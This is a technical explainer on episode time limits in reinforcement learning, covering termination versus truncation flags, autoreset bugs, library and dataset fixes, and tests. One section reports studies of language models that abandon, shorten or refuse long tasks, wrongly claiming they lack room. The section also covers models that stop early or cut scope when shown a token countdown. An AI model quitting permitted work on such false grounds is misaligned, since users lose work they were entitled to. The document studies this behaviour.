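Freezing the clock at its starting value after training, so that the agent always observes plenty of time, does not solve the problem either. In training the agent saw that value only in its starting positions, so its behaviour elsewhere would be unpredictable.

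Another risk is that the agent relies on the clock instead of its observations. If every episode starts in the same state and nothing is random, the best policy can be a fixed list of actions, one for each time step. Such policies can be easier to learn, as Pardo and colleagues note, but would fail as soon as something unexpected happened.

### Language models and the length of a task

A language model can run out of room in its context window or reach a cap on the length of its response. It has access to the text so far, so it could in principle work out how much it has used. But the cap is often not included in that text, and then the model cannot distinguish between two sessions with the same text and different caps.

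Models are also poor at judging how long their prompts are. *Context Language Models* (2026) compared three models' estimates of prompt length with the true lengths. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to underestimate, while GPT-5.4 was the most accurate. Inserting a correct token count partway through the prompt improved the estimates, especially when the count appeared close to where the model had to answer.

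Some models abandon or shorten a task as though they had less room than they do. Engineers use the metaphor *context anxiety* for this pattern in the output, without implying anything about feelings. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026), from MIT, was the first systematic study of it. The study tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the length of a complete answer is known in advance. It is 3 moves for 2 disks, 127 for 7 and 4,095 for 12.

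The researchers gave six models 30 puzzles at each of nine sizes and asked them to write out every move. The prompt did not mention a length limit. A language model searched each model's reasoning for statements that the full answer would be too long to write. They classed a failure as "anxiety-driven" if the model gave up and said it lacked room, and as "capability-driven" if it tried and got the answer wrong.

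| Model | Share of failures classed as anxiety-driven |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% |
| o4-mini | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% |

Responses with such statements were 15 percentage points less accurate than others, after adjusting for the model and the number of disks. Correct answers were 54% longer when the reasoning contained such statements.

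Igbinedion and colleagues attribute the behaviour to poor estimates of length. They showed each model its own solution and asked how many tokens it contained. The models overestimated by 24% when they had complained about length and underestimated by 19% when they had not. This fits the idea that models give up because they expect the answer to be too long. But the models made these estimates after answering, so giving up could instead have caused the overestimate. An abandoned answer is short, and a model that guesses a typical length will overestimate its length.

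Some of the complaints were also correct. Each move takes about 25 tokens in the Claude models, so a 12-disk solution needs about 102,000 tokens, but the study capped their output at 64,000. For DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, the solution takes about 53,000 of the 60,000 tokens allowed, which leaves little room for reasoning. These limits matter less for the accuracy figures, since no model solved more than about 4% of the 12-disk puzzles.

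The classification was also fairly noisy. Three people labelled 50 responses, and the automatic method flagged 21% of those they judged free of such complaints and missed 20% of those they judged to contain them. On a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, correct answers with complaints were shorter than those without, so the 54% increase may be specific to the Tower of Hanoi.

### Training the behaviour away

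The study's best evidence comes from further training of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers collected reasoning that had led to correct solutions, removed every example containing a complaint about length, and trained the model to imitate the rest. They trained a control version on the same amount of unfiltered correct reasoning. Both versions trained on puzzles with even numbers of disks, then were tested on odd numbers of disks and on grid puzzles, which neither had trained on.

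| Puzzle | Accuracy before training | After filtered training | After unfiltered training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| 5 × 5 grid | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |

With 30 puzzles per size, the filtered version solved only two more than the original model at 5 disks and one more at 7. Its lead over the control at 5 disks, 25 puzzles to 14, is more informative and suggests that imitating complaints about length substantially hurts performance. On the grid, the control improved almost as much as the filtered version, so most of that gain came from training on correct reasoning of any kind.

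Filtered training also reduced the complaints, from 28% to 12% of responses at 5 disks and from 63% to 34% at 7. A 7-disk solution takes only about 1,700 tokens, far below any of the caps in the study, so the original model's complaints at that size had little to do with a real limit.

### Wrapping up early in practice

Anthropic has documented similar behaviour in everyday use of its Claude models. In October 2025, its prompting guide described Claude Sonnet 4.5 as able to track its remaining context window and warned that Claude might try to wrap up its work as it approached the limit.

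In an engineering post on long coding projects, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a strong tendency to wrap up work early. *Compaction*, which replaces earlier parts of a session with a summary, was not enough to prevent this, so the engineers had to start a new session with an empty context window and pass on notes about the work so far. Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not wrap up early, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes these resets as "dead weight" once that model was in use.

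Anthropic's later guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, describes occasional cases of this behaviour in very long sessions, where the model suggests starting a new session or trims its own work. This happens most often when the surrounding software shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens, so the guide advises developers to hide the count where possible.

Developers can also show the model a countdown. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an optional token budget that the model uses to pace itself. If the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, the model may refuse the task, reduce its scope or stop early. If a bug in the developer's software makes the countdown run too fast, the model finishes sooner than it needs to.

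The Hopper's dive makes sense only if the episode really ends, and the same is true when a model wraps up its work as the countdown approaches zero. Wrapping up is a mistake if the software will compact the history and let the work continue. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* therefore suggests telling the model about automatic compaction and instructing it not to stop early.

In an experiment at Nvidia, described in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) let four models compact their own history and warned them when they were running out of room. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 usually gave its final answer after the first warning, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro usually compacted the history and carried on.

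Devoto and colleagues use "context anxiety" for a different behaviour, compacting long before it is necessary. With a budget of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 typically first compacted when the window was 29% full, compared with about 84% when it was instructed to wait until 85%. At budgets of this size and above, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than when the software managed the history for them. The researchers suggest that penalties for overlong responses during training may have taught Kimi K3 to save tokens, but they did not test this.

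### What would show the cause

None of this evidence shows that truncation during training caused the behaviour. A model that scored zero whenever it reached a length limit might well learn to avoid long tasks. But the behaviour could also have come from human writing, where people rarely list 4,095 moves in full, or from training that rewarded short answers. The results with GPT-OSS-20B show that further training can reduce the behaviour, but they provide little evidence about its origin. The improvement between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 does not identify the cause either, because Anthropic's accounts do not explain what changed in training.

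In a direct test, researchers would train several copies of one base model by reinforcement learning on the same tasks, with limits of, say, 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. They would train two copies at each limit, giving one a score of zero for every truncated response and excluding truncated responses from the other's training. No copy would see a token count or receive a separate penalty for length. The researchers would then give all the copies the same generous cap and a set of puzzles with known solution lengths.

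If truncation is the cause, the copies that received zero for responses cut off at the limit should tend to give up at lengths close to their own training limit, even though the new cap is much higher. The copies that never trained on truncated responses should do this much less often. If all the copies give up at about the same length, the cause probably lies in the base model. The test should measure how often each copy gives up as well as how often it is right, because training with a short limit also gives a copy less practice at long answers, which could also lower its accuracy.

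## End-of-episode flags and automatic resets in software

To handle a time-out correctly, a learning algorithm needs the observation that followed the last action and a signal that the task did not end. For years, the most common software interface put both in places where programmers rarely looked.

### One flag with two meanings

OpenAI's Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, returned four items at each step: the observation, the reward, a flag called "done", and a dictionary called "info" for everything else. The flag meant only that the environment needed a reset. When a time limit ended the episode, Gym's time-limit wrapper (a layer of code around the environment) added an entry called "TimeLimit.truncated" to the dictionary.

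A training program that never reads that entry still runs without errors, and many never read it. The Farama Foundation blames missing documentation, which let tutorials spread the mistake. On 21 July 2022 it checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" and found that only the tutorial for Google's TensorFlow Agents handled time-outs correctly. Google had noticed the problem and designed its own interface, which returns a discount factor instead of "done". The factor is zero only after a termination, so the learner can multiply the next state's value by it without checking why the episode ended.

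Gym 0.25.0, released on 13 July 2022, introduced a version of the step command that returns five items, with "terminated" and "truncated" in place of "done". The Farama Foundation's *Gym Release Notes* justify the change by stating that most implementations of deep reinforcement learning were incorrect. The new version was optional at first and became the default in Gym 0.26.0 on 6 September 2022. Gymnasium, which started as a copy of Gym 0.26, kept the new version.

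The designers deliberately broke old programs so that somebody would have to look at the code: a program that expects four items crashes when it receives five. They also considered a "done" flag with extra information hidden inside it, an integer with four possible values, and a discount factor like Google's, but all three would have let old programs keep running with the old mistake. The discount factor would also have put part of the learning algorithm into an interface meant only for environments.

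Programmers can still fix the crash incorrectly. The quickest way to get an old program running again is to add the line `done = terminated or truncated`. The Farama Foundation's *v21 to v26 Migration Guide* recommends this line for deciding when to reset, which is correct. But using the combined flag in a value target brings back the old error of treating truncation as termination.

The distinction between termination and truncation is among the easiest implementation details to get wrong without noticing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it the most consequential implementation detail in the field, but that is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which the correction made no difference.

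### When both flags are true

If a humanoid falls on exactly its 1,000th step, the last step allowed, Gymnasium sets both "terminated" and "truncated" to true, because "truncated" is true whenever the episode reaches the limit. The correct target is r, as for any other termination. The formula r + γ(1 − terminated)V(s′) gives this target because it doesn't use "truncated".

Gym's old interface could not represent an episode that was both terminated and truncated on the same step. It distinguished only "continuing", "terminated" and "truncated", and counted a fall on the last step allowed by the time limit as a termination. The old `TimeLimit.truncated` entry in the `info` dictionary is therefore equivalent to "truncated and not terminated" in the new interface.

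The change started an argument in *[Bug Report] TimeLimit wrapper logic has changed*, a discussion on Gym's GitHub page. Antonin Raffin, a developer of the popular algorithm library Stable-Baselines3, argued that a time limit cuts nothing off if the task has already ended, so "truncated" should be false. Raffin also warned that the new behaviour would silently break Stable-Baselines3. Gym's maintainers replied that two independent flags carry strictly more information, and that library developers should adapt.

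No one convincingly answered Raffin's question about what the extra information would be used for. It also carries a risk. If a program adds γV(s′) whenever "truncated" is true, a robot that falls on the last step is credited with future reward as if it had kept walking. Programs should therefore check for termination first.

### Automatic resets, step by step

Training usually runs many copies of an environment in parallel, and Gymnasium calls such a group a *vector environment*. The copies finish their episodes at different times, and waiting for the slowest would waste computing time. The software therefore resets each copy separately, which it can do at either of two moments.

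Take two short episodes in one copy, the first with observations s₀, s₁, s₂ and the second with s₀′, s₁′, s₂′. The program calls "reset" once and then calls "step" repeatedly:

| Call | Same-step mode returns | Same-step mode stores apart | Next-step mode returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | s₀ | | s₀ |
| Step 1 | s₁ | | s₁ |
| Step 2 (first episode ends) | s₀′ | s₂ | s₂ |
| Step 3 | s₁′ | | s₀′ (action ignored) |
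| Step 4 | Start of a third episode | s₂′ | s₁′ |
| Step 5 | | | s₂′ |

In *same-step mode*, the second call carries out the last action, reaches s₂ and immediately resets the environment. It returns the reward and end flags of the old episode with the first observation of the new one. It stores the old episode's last observation, s₂, in the "info" dictionary under the key "final_obs".

In *next-step mode*, the second call returns s₂ in the normal place. The agent then chooses an action for s₂ as if the episode were still running. The third call discards this action, resets the environment and returns s₀′ with a reward of 0. A program that records every call will store a transition from s₂ to s₀′ that never happened in the task. It must *mask* this transition (exclude it from training).

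Gym and early versions of Gymnasium used same-step mode. Towers, Terry and Kwiatkowski (2024) explain in *Gymnasium v1.0* that they switched to next-step mode because same-step mode put an observation the algorithm needs in "info", which was meant for auxiliary data. Four months later, Gymnasium 1.1 offered both modes, plus one in which the program does its own resetting, and kept next-step as the default. Towers (2025) points out in *Deep Dive* that training code has to be written for a specific mode because the number of calls per episode differs between modes.

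Next-step mode wastes one call per episode, which is a sixth of all calls if episodes last five steps and about a thousandth if they last 1,000. But it can be faster when resets are slow, as in Atari games and physics simulators, because in same-step mode all the other copies may have to wait while one takes a step and then resets. *The Value of Autoresetting*, a blog post comparing the two modes, describes same-step mode as simpler to program, since every recorded step is real.

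### What goes wrong in an advantage calculation

PPO does not train its policy on value targets directly. It uses the *advantage* of an action, which measures how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. The one-step version is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. *Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), the usual method, also adds the δ of later steps in the same episode, each multiplied by another factor of γλ. The setting λ lies between 0 and 1 and is often 0.95.

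Suppose a walking robot stumbles on its last step before a time-out. The reward is 1 and γ is 0.99. The critic estimates the value of s₁ as 30, the stumbling state s₂ as 20 and the fresh start s₀′ as 100.

| Handling | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 + 0.99 × 20 − 30 | −9.2 |
| Time-out treated as a termination | 1 − 30 | −29 |
| Same-step mode, returned observation used as s′ | 1 + 0.99 × 100 − 30 | +70 |
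| Next-step mode, false transition not masked | 0 + 0.99 × 100 − 20 | +79 |
| Sum not cut between episodes | −9.2 + 0.99 × 0.95 × 79 | +65 |

The same-step mistake gives the robot credit for the reset. The algorithm overvalues stumbling just before the time limit because a healthy robot appears immediately afterwards. If the episode had really terminated at s₂, the mistake would have been harmless, because the algorithm would have multiplied the wrong value by zero.

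The next-step mistake rewards an action that the environment ignored. It also trains the critic to value s₂ at 99 instead of 20, and the otherwise correct calculation for the previous step then uses that inflated value.

The last mistake can occur even in a program that masks the false transition. If the GAE sum continues across the boundary, the advantage of the false transition contributes to the advantage of the real step before it. The remedy in both modes is to restart the sum wherever either flag is true.

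*Jaxnasium* (2026), a library of environments, resets automatically and keeps the final observation in "info", much like Gymnasium's same-step mode. In *rl-triton*, the caller must supply the value at a truncation to the advantage routines separately, because the next value in the buffer belongs to another episode.

A program can look up the right observation and still get it in the wrong form. Many programs use a wrapper to rescale observations before passing them to the critic. In Gymnasium 1.1, several wrappers did not support same-step mode because they would have processed the returned observation but left "final_obs" unchanged. With a rescaling wrapper, the critic would then have received a final observation on a different scale from the ones it was trained on. Stable-Baselines3 had this bug in its own normalising wrapper until February 2021.

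### Bugs in training libraries

Stable-Baselines3 originally treated every "done" as a termination. According to its *Changelog*, version 1.1.0 corrected this on 1 July 2021 for off-policy algorithms, which learn from stored experience and include DQN, SAC and TD3. The replay buffer recorded which endings were time-outs and cleared their "done" marker when the algorithm sampled them. On-policy algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from fresh experience, were corrected in version 1.4.0 on 18 January 2022. For the more than six months between these releases, the library's SAC and PPO handled time-outs differently, which confounded comparisons between them on tasks with time limits.

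The first correction exposed another fault, in a memory-saving option in Stable-Baselines3. A replay buffer normally stores both the observation and the next observation of each transition. The option halves this storage by keeping each observation once and reading the next one from the following slot. At the end of an episode, that slot holds the first observation of the new episode. This was harmless as long as every ending counted as a termination, because the algorithm ignored the next state's value. Once time-outs were bootstrapped, the algorithm used the value of the new episode's first state instead of the old episode's final state.

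The report *[Bug] optimize_memory_usage not compatible with handle_timeout_termination* demonstrates the fault in MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. At a time-out after 200 steps, the car was at position −0.494 and moving. The memory-saving buffer supplied the starting state of the next attempt, which had position −0.517 and a speed of zero. The two states are close, and the reporter could not find a simple case in which training was visibly worse. The difference could be much larger in a task where the robot ends far from where it started. Since version 1.6.0, released in July 2022, a program that enables both options stops with an error.

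CleanRL, a collection of single-file algorithms, used a replay buffer with the same time-out setting. *MountainCar-v0 Regression Investigation* records that CleanRL's DQN stopped solving MountainCar. The developers traced the failure to the buffer and found that DQN worked again, at least with their settings, when they turned off time-out handling. The investigation does not establish why, or whether the buffer was receiving the right final observation. If a program was tuned with a bug present, fixing the bug can lower its score, so a lower score does not prove that the fix is wrong.

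A user pointed out that CleanRL's PPO for continuous actions combines "terminated" and "truncated" into a "done" flag before it calculates advantages, so every time-out inside a batch gets a next value of zero. The correct version uses "terminated" for the value target and the combined flag only to restart the GAE sum. In same-step mode, it must also run the final observation through the critic.

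Errors in a replay buffer can produce samples that mix two episodes. Atari agents usually receive a stack of recent frames so that they can detect movement. The bug report *Bug for truncated episodes in replaybuffer* (theovincent, 2023) showed that Dopamine's replay buffer could build such a stack from the last frame of a truncated episode and the first frame of the next. The check for valid samples did not look back far enough, and the report proposes extending it by the length of the stack. FastTD3, a fast version of TD3, had a related fault when it added up rewards over several steps. When its buffer was full, it could pair an observation from one episode with a next observation from another. *Fix replay buffer issues when n_steps > 1* corrected the sampling.

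In 2025, a user of RLlib, a library for large-scale training, described a possible fault on its discussion forum under the title *PPO bug*. RLlib adds an artificial step to the end of each episode for its calculations. According to the user, the library leaves the "terminated" flag on the last real step as well, and the calculation then discards the value of the state before the final action.

In the user's example, the agent moves from state A to state B, then receives a reward of 1 and the episode terminates. With λ = 0, γ = 0.99 and a value of 0.95 for B, the target for A should be 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. The program returned 0, so the agent would never learn that reaching B was worthwhile. The user proposed keeping the flag only on the artificial step. The only reply came from an automated assistant, and no RLlib developer confirmed the bug or the proposed fix.

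### Bugs in environments

In Gymnasium, the humanoid and other walking robots receive a "healthy" bonus for each upright step. Before version 5 of these environments, the software also gave the bonus on the step when the robot fell. With the humanoid's usual settings, this adds only 5 points per episode. But the critic's target on the terminating step is the reward alone, so the critic learns to overvalue falling by about 5 points. Version 5, announced in October 2024, gives the bonus only to healthy robots, and the Farama Foundation reports faster learning as a result.

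In AntMaze, a four-legged robot walks through a maze to a goal. In the environment's continuing version, the goal moves each time the robot reaches it. The software moved the goal before checking whether the robot was there, so the check always failed, and a robot that reached every goal scored zero, the same as one that never moved. Version 4 of the environment fixed this in September 2023 by computing the reward before moving the goal, according to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes*. The same environment also had a missing scale factor, which could make the robot start in a state that already counted as terminal.

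Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, found that Gymnasium 1.3's vector statistics were wrong in same-step mode. After the first episode in each copy of an environment, they omitted the first reward of every episode and counted one step too few. This did not affect training, but the reported scores were wrong until version 1.4. The paper also collects boundary faults that others had reported in multi-agent libraries. In SuperSuit, for example, information from the reset overwrote the final observation, and Tianshou 0.4.2 lost rewards that an agent earned while its opponent was moving.

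### Lost lives in Atari games

Splitting "done" into two flags left open how to handle an Atari player losing one of several lives. Programs that treat a lost life as the end of an episode send "terminated", although the game goes on. This has the same effect as Honda and colleagues' hidden collision penalty. If the agent could expect another 200 points with its remaining lives, leaving them out of the target acts as a penalty of nearly 200 points that doesn't appear in the game's score.

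*Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017), an attempt to reproduce DQN, concludes that treating the loss of a life as the end of an episode was essential to the original agent's performance, although the DQN paper barely described this rule. It also points out that the rule hides how one life affects the next. In *Breakout*, the player breaks bricks with a ball, and broken bricks stay broken after a life is lost. An agent that plays its first life well therefore starts its next episode with fewer bricks left to score from.

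Ending an episode whenever the agent loses a life can conflict with demonstration data. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) trained agents partly on demonstrations by an expert who kept playing after losing a life. Its training episodes ran until the game was over or the agent had taken 50,000 steps, so that the agents' own experience followed the same rule as the demonstrations.

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports that Rainbow and IQN, two successors to DQN, kept its practice of ending training episodes when a life is lost. Some later programs let the game continue after a lost life but still record a termination flag in the replay buffer. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) compared agents trained with and without this flag and concluded that their scores cannot validly be compared. Two agents can therefore train on different targets even if the papers describing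 them both report that episodes end at game over.

Stable-Baselines3's Atari wrapper applies the life-loss rule by default. After a lost life, a call to "reset" may perform only a step in which the player does nothing, so the new episode continues the old game. The developers added a warning about this to the documentation in December 2025, according to Stable-Baselines3's *Changelog*. Setting "terminal_on_life_loss" to false makes each reset start a new game.

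### Tests that catch these errors

Good learning performance is weak evidence that the software is correct. Gou and Lu trained PPO on four simulated control tasks and deliberately corrupted the observations, actions, rewards and end flags passed between the environment and the training program. The faults ranged from changing a single value to changing every value. They tried to detect these faults from the learning curves, first by checking for a minimum improvement and then by comparing final scores with those of ten fault-free runs.

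The first check caught at most 10% of runs and the second at most 21%, except when every value was wrong. On Pendulum, where the agent swings up a pole and balances it, both checks passed all three runs in which every time-out was sent as a termination. Most of the faults did little damage to the final policy in these tasks. They are hard to detect from the score because changing the random seed changes it about as much. Gou and Lu caution that the damage could be greater with rare rewards, long tasks or replay buffers.

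Tests with known answers are more sensitive. The simplest uses the earlier worked example, in which every step gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99. If the critic's estimate settles well below the correct value of 100, the program is treating time-outs as terminations. But this test cannot detect a mix-up between the final observation and the next episode's first one, because both have the same value.

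A small change solves this. Let the first step of each episode pay 100 points and lead to a second state, where every later step pays 1. The first observation now has a value of 199 and the second still has a value of 100. With a limit of ten steps and one-step targets, a critic's estimate for the second state settles at these values:

| Handling of the time-out | Constant reward | 100 points for the first step |
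|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 100 |
| Treated as a termination | 9 | 8 |
| Next episode's first observation used as the final one | 100 | 1,081 |
| False transition not masked | 91 | 983 |

The numbers near 1,000 appear because the critic learns that every time-out leads to another 100-point start. This test would have revealed the conflict between Stable-Baselines3's two buffer options, which was barely noticeable in MountainCar.

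The training code also needs a test of all four combinations of the end flags. With a reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a next value of 20, the target should be 20.8 when "terminated" is false and 1 when it is true, regardless of "truncated". The case with both flags true exposes code that checks for truncation first.

To check logs, Gou and Lu used an environment that gives a reward of 1 on the first step, 2 on the second and so on, and terminates after five steps. Every episode should have a return of 15 and a length of 5. Gymnasium 1.3 reported a return of 14 and a length of 4 for the later episodes, so the missing reward is the one from the first step.

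They also propose a *step ledger* for use during real training. One wrapper records what the environment received and returned, another records what the training program sent and received, and a separate program compares the two records step by step. They used the ledger in 585 corrupted runs across three of the four tasks, and it located the fault in every run. It increased training time on Pendulum by a median of 3%.

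A ledger cannot detect a fault inside the environment, because both sides record the same wrong number. AntMaze would have passed, since both would have recorded zeros. Catching that bug requires a test that places the robot on the goal and checks that it gets the reward. Similarly, placing a humanoid on the floor would have revealed the misplaced bonus.

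## Episode boundaries in stored datasets

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns only from existing recordings. Researchers use it where trial and error would be slow or dangerous, as with real robots. The recordings come from earlier agents, hand-written controllers or people operating a robot by remote control.

Mistakes about episode boundaries are harder to undo in a stored dataset than in ordinary training. An agent with a simulator can revisit a state it undervalues and collect the reward that follows, but an offline agent cannot. If the dataset omits what came after a time-out, or records the wrong observation there, more training on the same data only fits the error more closely.

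People often train agents on datasets that someone else recorded. In *RLDS*, Ramos, Girgin and colleagues (2021) proposed a common storage format, partly because the definitions of a step, a transition and an episode varied between datasets. Many public datasets contained only state-action pairs, with no record of their order.

### A transition that never happened

D4RL, released in 2020, is a popular collection of datasets for offline learning, many of them from simulated robots. According to the Farama Foundation's *D4RL* page, each dataset stores its episodes one after another in long arrays. Each row holds the observation, action and reward for one step, along with two flags. "Terminals" is true when an episode ends because of something like a fall, and "timeouts" is true when it reaches the maximum length.

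The basic layout has no column for the next observation, so a program usually takes it from the row below. Suppose the first episode times out after three actions:

| Row | Observation | Action | Time-out flag | Next observation, from the row below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₀ | a₀ | False | s₁ |
| 2 | s₁ | a₁ | False | s₂ |
| 3 | s₂ | a₂ | True | s₀′ |
| 4 | s₀′ | a₀′ | False | s₁′ |

Action a₂ led to a state s₃, but s₃ has no row because the agent never acted there. Row 3 therefore becomes a false transition from the end of one episode to the start of the next. Automatic resets can produce the same error, but the true final observation is then usually available somewhere, while a stored dataset may have lost it permanently.

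The wrong observation does no harm at a termination, but the program must handle it at a time-out. In the previous section's test task, the correct estimate was 100. Using the next episode's first observation gave 1,081, treating the time-out as a termination gave 8, and dropping the last row gave 100.

D4RL includes a conversion function, "qlearning_dataset", that adds the next observations. At a time-out, it drops the last row by default, and its documentation describes an option that keeps the row and marks it as done. Dropping the row is the better choice for a walking robot, since it loses one step in 1,000. It is riskier when the only reward comes at the end, because if a recording stops at the moment of success and carries a time-out flag, dropping the last row deletes the reward.

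### Three formats compared

RLDS stores each episode as its own sequence of steps. Minari, the Farama Foundation's successor to D4RL's data collection, also stores episodes separately. Both include the final observation, so an episode has one more observation than actions. As PavelCz (2022) explains in *Don't override terminal observation when using AutoResetWrapper*, the agent receives the last observation but never acts on it.

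| | D4RL | RLDS | Minari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Flat arrays covering all episodes | Episodes containing steps | One record per episode |
| Start of an episode | Row after an end flag | "is_first" is true | First entry of the record |
| Termination | "terminals" is true | "is_last" and "is_terminal" are true | "terminations" is true |
| Time-out | "timeouts" is true | "is_last" is true, "is_terminal" is false | "truncations" is true |
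| Discount | Not stored | "discount", stored with each reward | Not stored |
| Observations for 3 actions | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Last stored step | Last action and its reward | Final observation only; action, reward and discount have no meaning | Last action and its reward, plus one extra observation |
| Making transitions | Conversion function drops the last step or marks it as done | Library tools shift the fields | Pair each observation with the next in the same record |

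D4RL and RLDS put their similar-looking end flags on different steps. D4RL puts the flag on the row of the last action, while RLDS puts it on the next step, which holds only the observation the action led to. Suppose a programmer converts a three-action episode from D4RL to RLDS by copying the flags row by row. The third row, with the last action and its reward, now has "is_last" set to true, so any program that follows the RLDS rules will ignore that reward. If the rewards were 0, 0 and 1, the converted episode will appear to be a failure instead of a success.

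Reward columns are similarly ambiguous. RLDS normally stores each step as state, action, reward, where the reward results from that action. Some algorithms use the order reward, state, action, where the reward results from the *previous* action. If a program reads data in the first order as if it were in the second, it assigns every reward to an action one step too early. Ramos and colleagues supply tools to convert between the two orders. Converting from the first to the second moves the undefined reward from the last step to the first.

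A good format also lets users move the boundaries later. Two sample datasets released with RLDS come from a simulated robot arm that has to put a can in the right place. Every episode lasts 400 steps, and a tag marks the step at which the arm completed the task. Users can keep the fixed length or cut each episode at the tag. If the recordings had stopped at success, users could not restore the later steps.

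### What conversions change

Converting old files has taken more than one attempt. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue offers D4RL data in RLDS form. Version 1.1.0 of the data for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, added "is_last". Version 1.2.0 made a further change, described in the version notes only as "Updated to take into account the next observation". The Hopper data went through the same two changes.

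The missing "is_last" flag mattered most for HalfCheetah, whose episodes all end in time-outs. In such data "is_terminal" should be false on every step, so without "is_last" a program that joined the episodes into one array would find no flag marking where each one ended. If two papers report results on this dataset without giving the version number, their results may come from training on different final steps.

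TorchRL, the PyTorch project's reinforcement learning library, has its own loader for D4RL. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.data.datasets.d4rl* includes a warning that D4RL's formatting "can be inconsistent". By default, the loader uses D4RL's conversion function if the D4RL software is installed, in which case the time-out flag may be missing. Otherwise, it downloads the raw file and builds the transitions itself. The same line of code can therefore produce different episode boundaries on two computers. An earlier version of PyTorch's documentation gives a different default, in which the loader gets the data from the D4RL environment.

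The loader also replaces the next observation with zeros wherever an episode ends, including at time-outs by default. This removes the false jump to the next episode, but a program that correctly bootstraps at time-outs will then use the critic's value for an all-zero observation. In Hopper, the first number in an observation is the height of the torso, so this observation describes a robot on the floor. Users who want to bootstrap at time-outs have to exclude these rows or recover the real observations.

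Writing the data can also create false boundaries. PyTorch's *Data layout*, a guide to storing experience in TorchRL, describes a format in which each row should hold consecutive steps from one copy of the environment. If several processes write at once, a row can join two unrelated episodes. Marking the end of every collected batch as a truncation prevents this, but adds cuts that never happened in the task. The length of the stored episodes then depends on the batch size, which most people would change only for speed. The guide recommends writing complete episodes where possible.

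It also advises against padding, which means adding empty steps to short episodes so that all episodes are the same length. Every later calculation then has to skip the empty steps. In a forum thread, *Should we split the trajectories prior to calculating the loss*, a user computed a DQN agent's training error twice on the same data and got 91.7 for the flat array but 34.0 after splitting the data into padded episodes. A reply suggested that the second calculation had included the empty steps in its average.

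### The AntMaze discrepancy

A dataset's successor can share its name and purpose and still give different results. D4RL's maintainers now direct users to Minari, which includes newly recorded datasets named after the old ones. The Farama Foundation's *D4RL* page for Minari explains that some differ from the originals, although the same principles produced them. For example, the foundation's *PointMaze D4RL dataset* tutorial re-creates the data for maze tasks with a simple ball, using the same type of route planner in a rewritten environment.

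AntMaze, the maze task with the four-legged robot, has proved difficult. In *Has Offline RL success on antmaze been reproduced with Minari's antmaze datasets*, a question on Minari's GitHub page, the user perrin-isir reports that implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard offline algorithm, works on the D4RL data but fails on Minari's medium and large mazes. Both runs used the same settings, including the usual practice of subtracting 1 from every reward. The robot had learned something, since it sometimes reached very easy targets, and the algorithm worked on Minari's smallest maze.

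D4RL and Minari divide experience into episodes very differently. TensorFlow's catalogue lists 10,768 episodes in D4RL's latest medium-maze dataset and 13,517 in its latest large-maze dataset. According to the Farama Foundation's *Medium-Play* page, Minari's medium dataset has 1,000 episodes and a million steps. Its episodes do not end when the robot reaches the goal, and no new goal appears, so the robot stays there and keeps collecting reward. The robot often arrives after 200 or 300 steps, and one user estimates that only about 250,000 of the million steps are useful.

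To test whether the extra steps caused the problem, the user regenerated the medium dataset with each episode cut at the moment of success. This brought no improvement, and neither did going back to an older version of the physics simulator.

There is no clear theoretical reason to blame the extra steps either. After the subtraction, the reward is −1 for each step spent away from the goal and 0 for each step at the goal, so staying there forever has a value of 0, the same as terminating there. How a program labels the cut could still matter, because the algorithm would use its own estimate of the goal state's value after a truncation but zero after a termination.

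Minari also splits each observation into 27 numbers about the robot's body and separate entries for its position and its goal, whereas D4RL puts 29 numbers in one list. The AntMaze reward bug described earlier is an unlikely explanation, since the dataset uses the version of the environment that fixed it. The cause is still unknown, so a score on one AntMaze dataset should not substitute for a score on the other.

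### Steps of different lengths

A live environment normally has one step length, but a pooled dataset can mix several. One laboratory may record its robot every 20 milliseconds and another every 40. The discount factor applies once per step, so it has to change with the step length:

γ_new = γ_old^(new step length / old step length)

A discount factor of 0.99 per 20 ms step is equivalent to 0.99² = 0.9801 per 40 ms step, and to about 0.995 per 10 ms step. Suppose a robot will receive a reward of 100 in two seconds. At γ = 0.99, the discounted value of that reward is 36.6 in the 20 ms data, where it is 100 steps away, and 60.5 in the 40 ms data, where it is 50 steps away. Using 0.9801 for the 40 ms data makes both values 36.6. Per-step rewards, such as a bonus for staying upright, also need scaling, or the 20 ms data will give twice as much reward per second as the 40 ms data.

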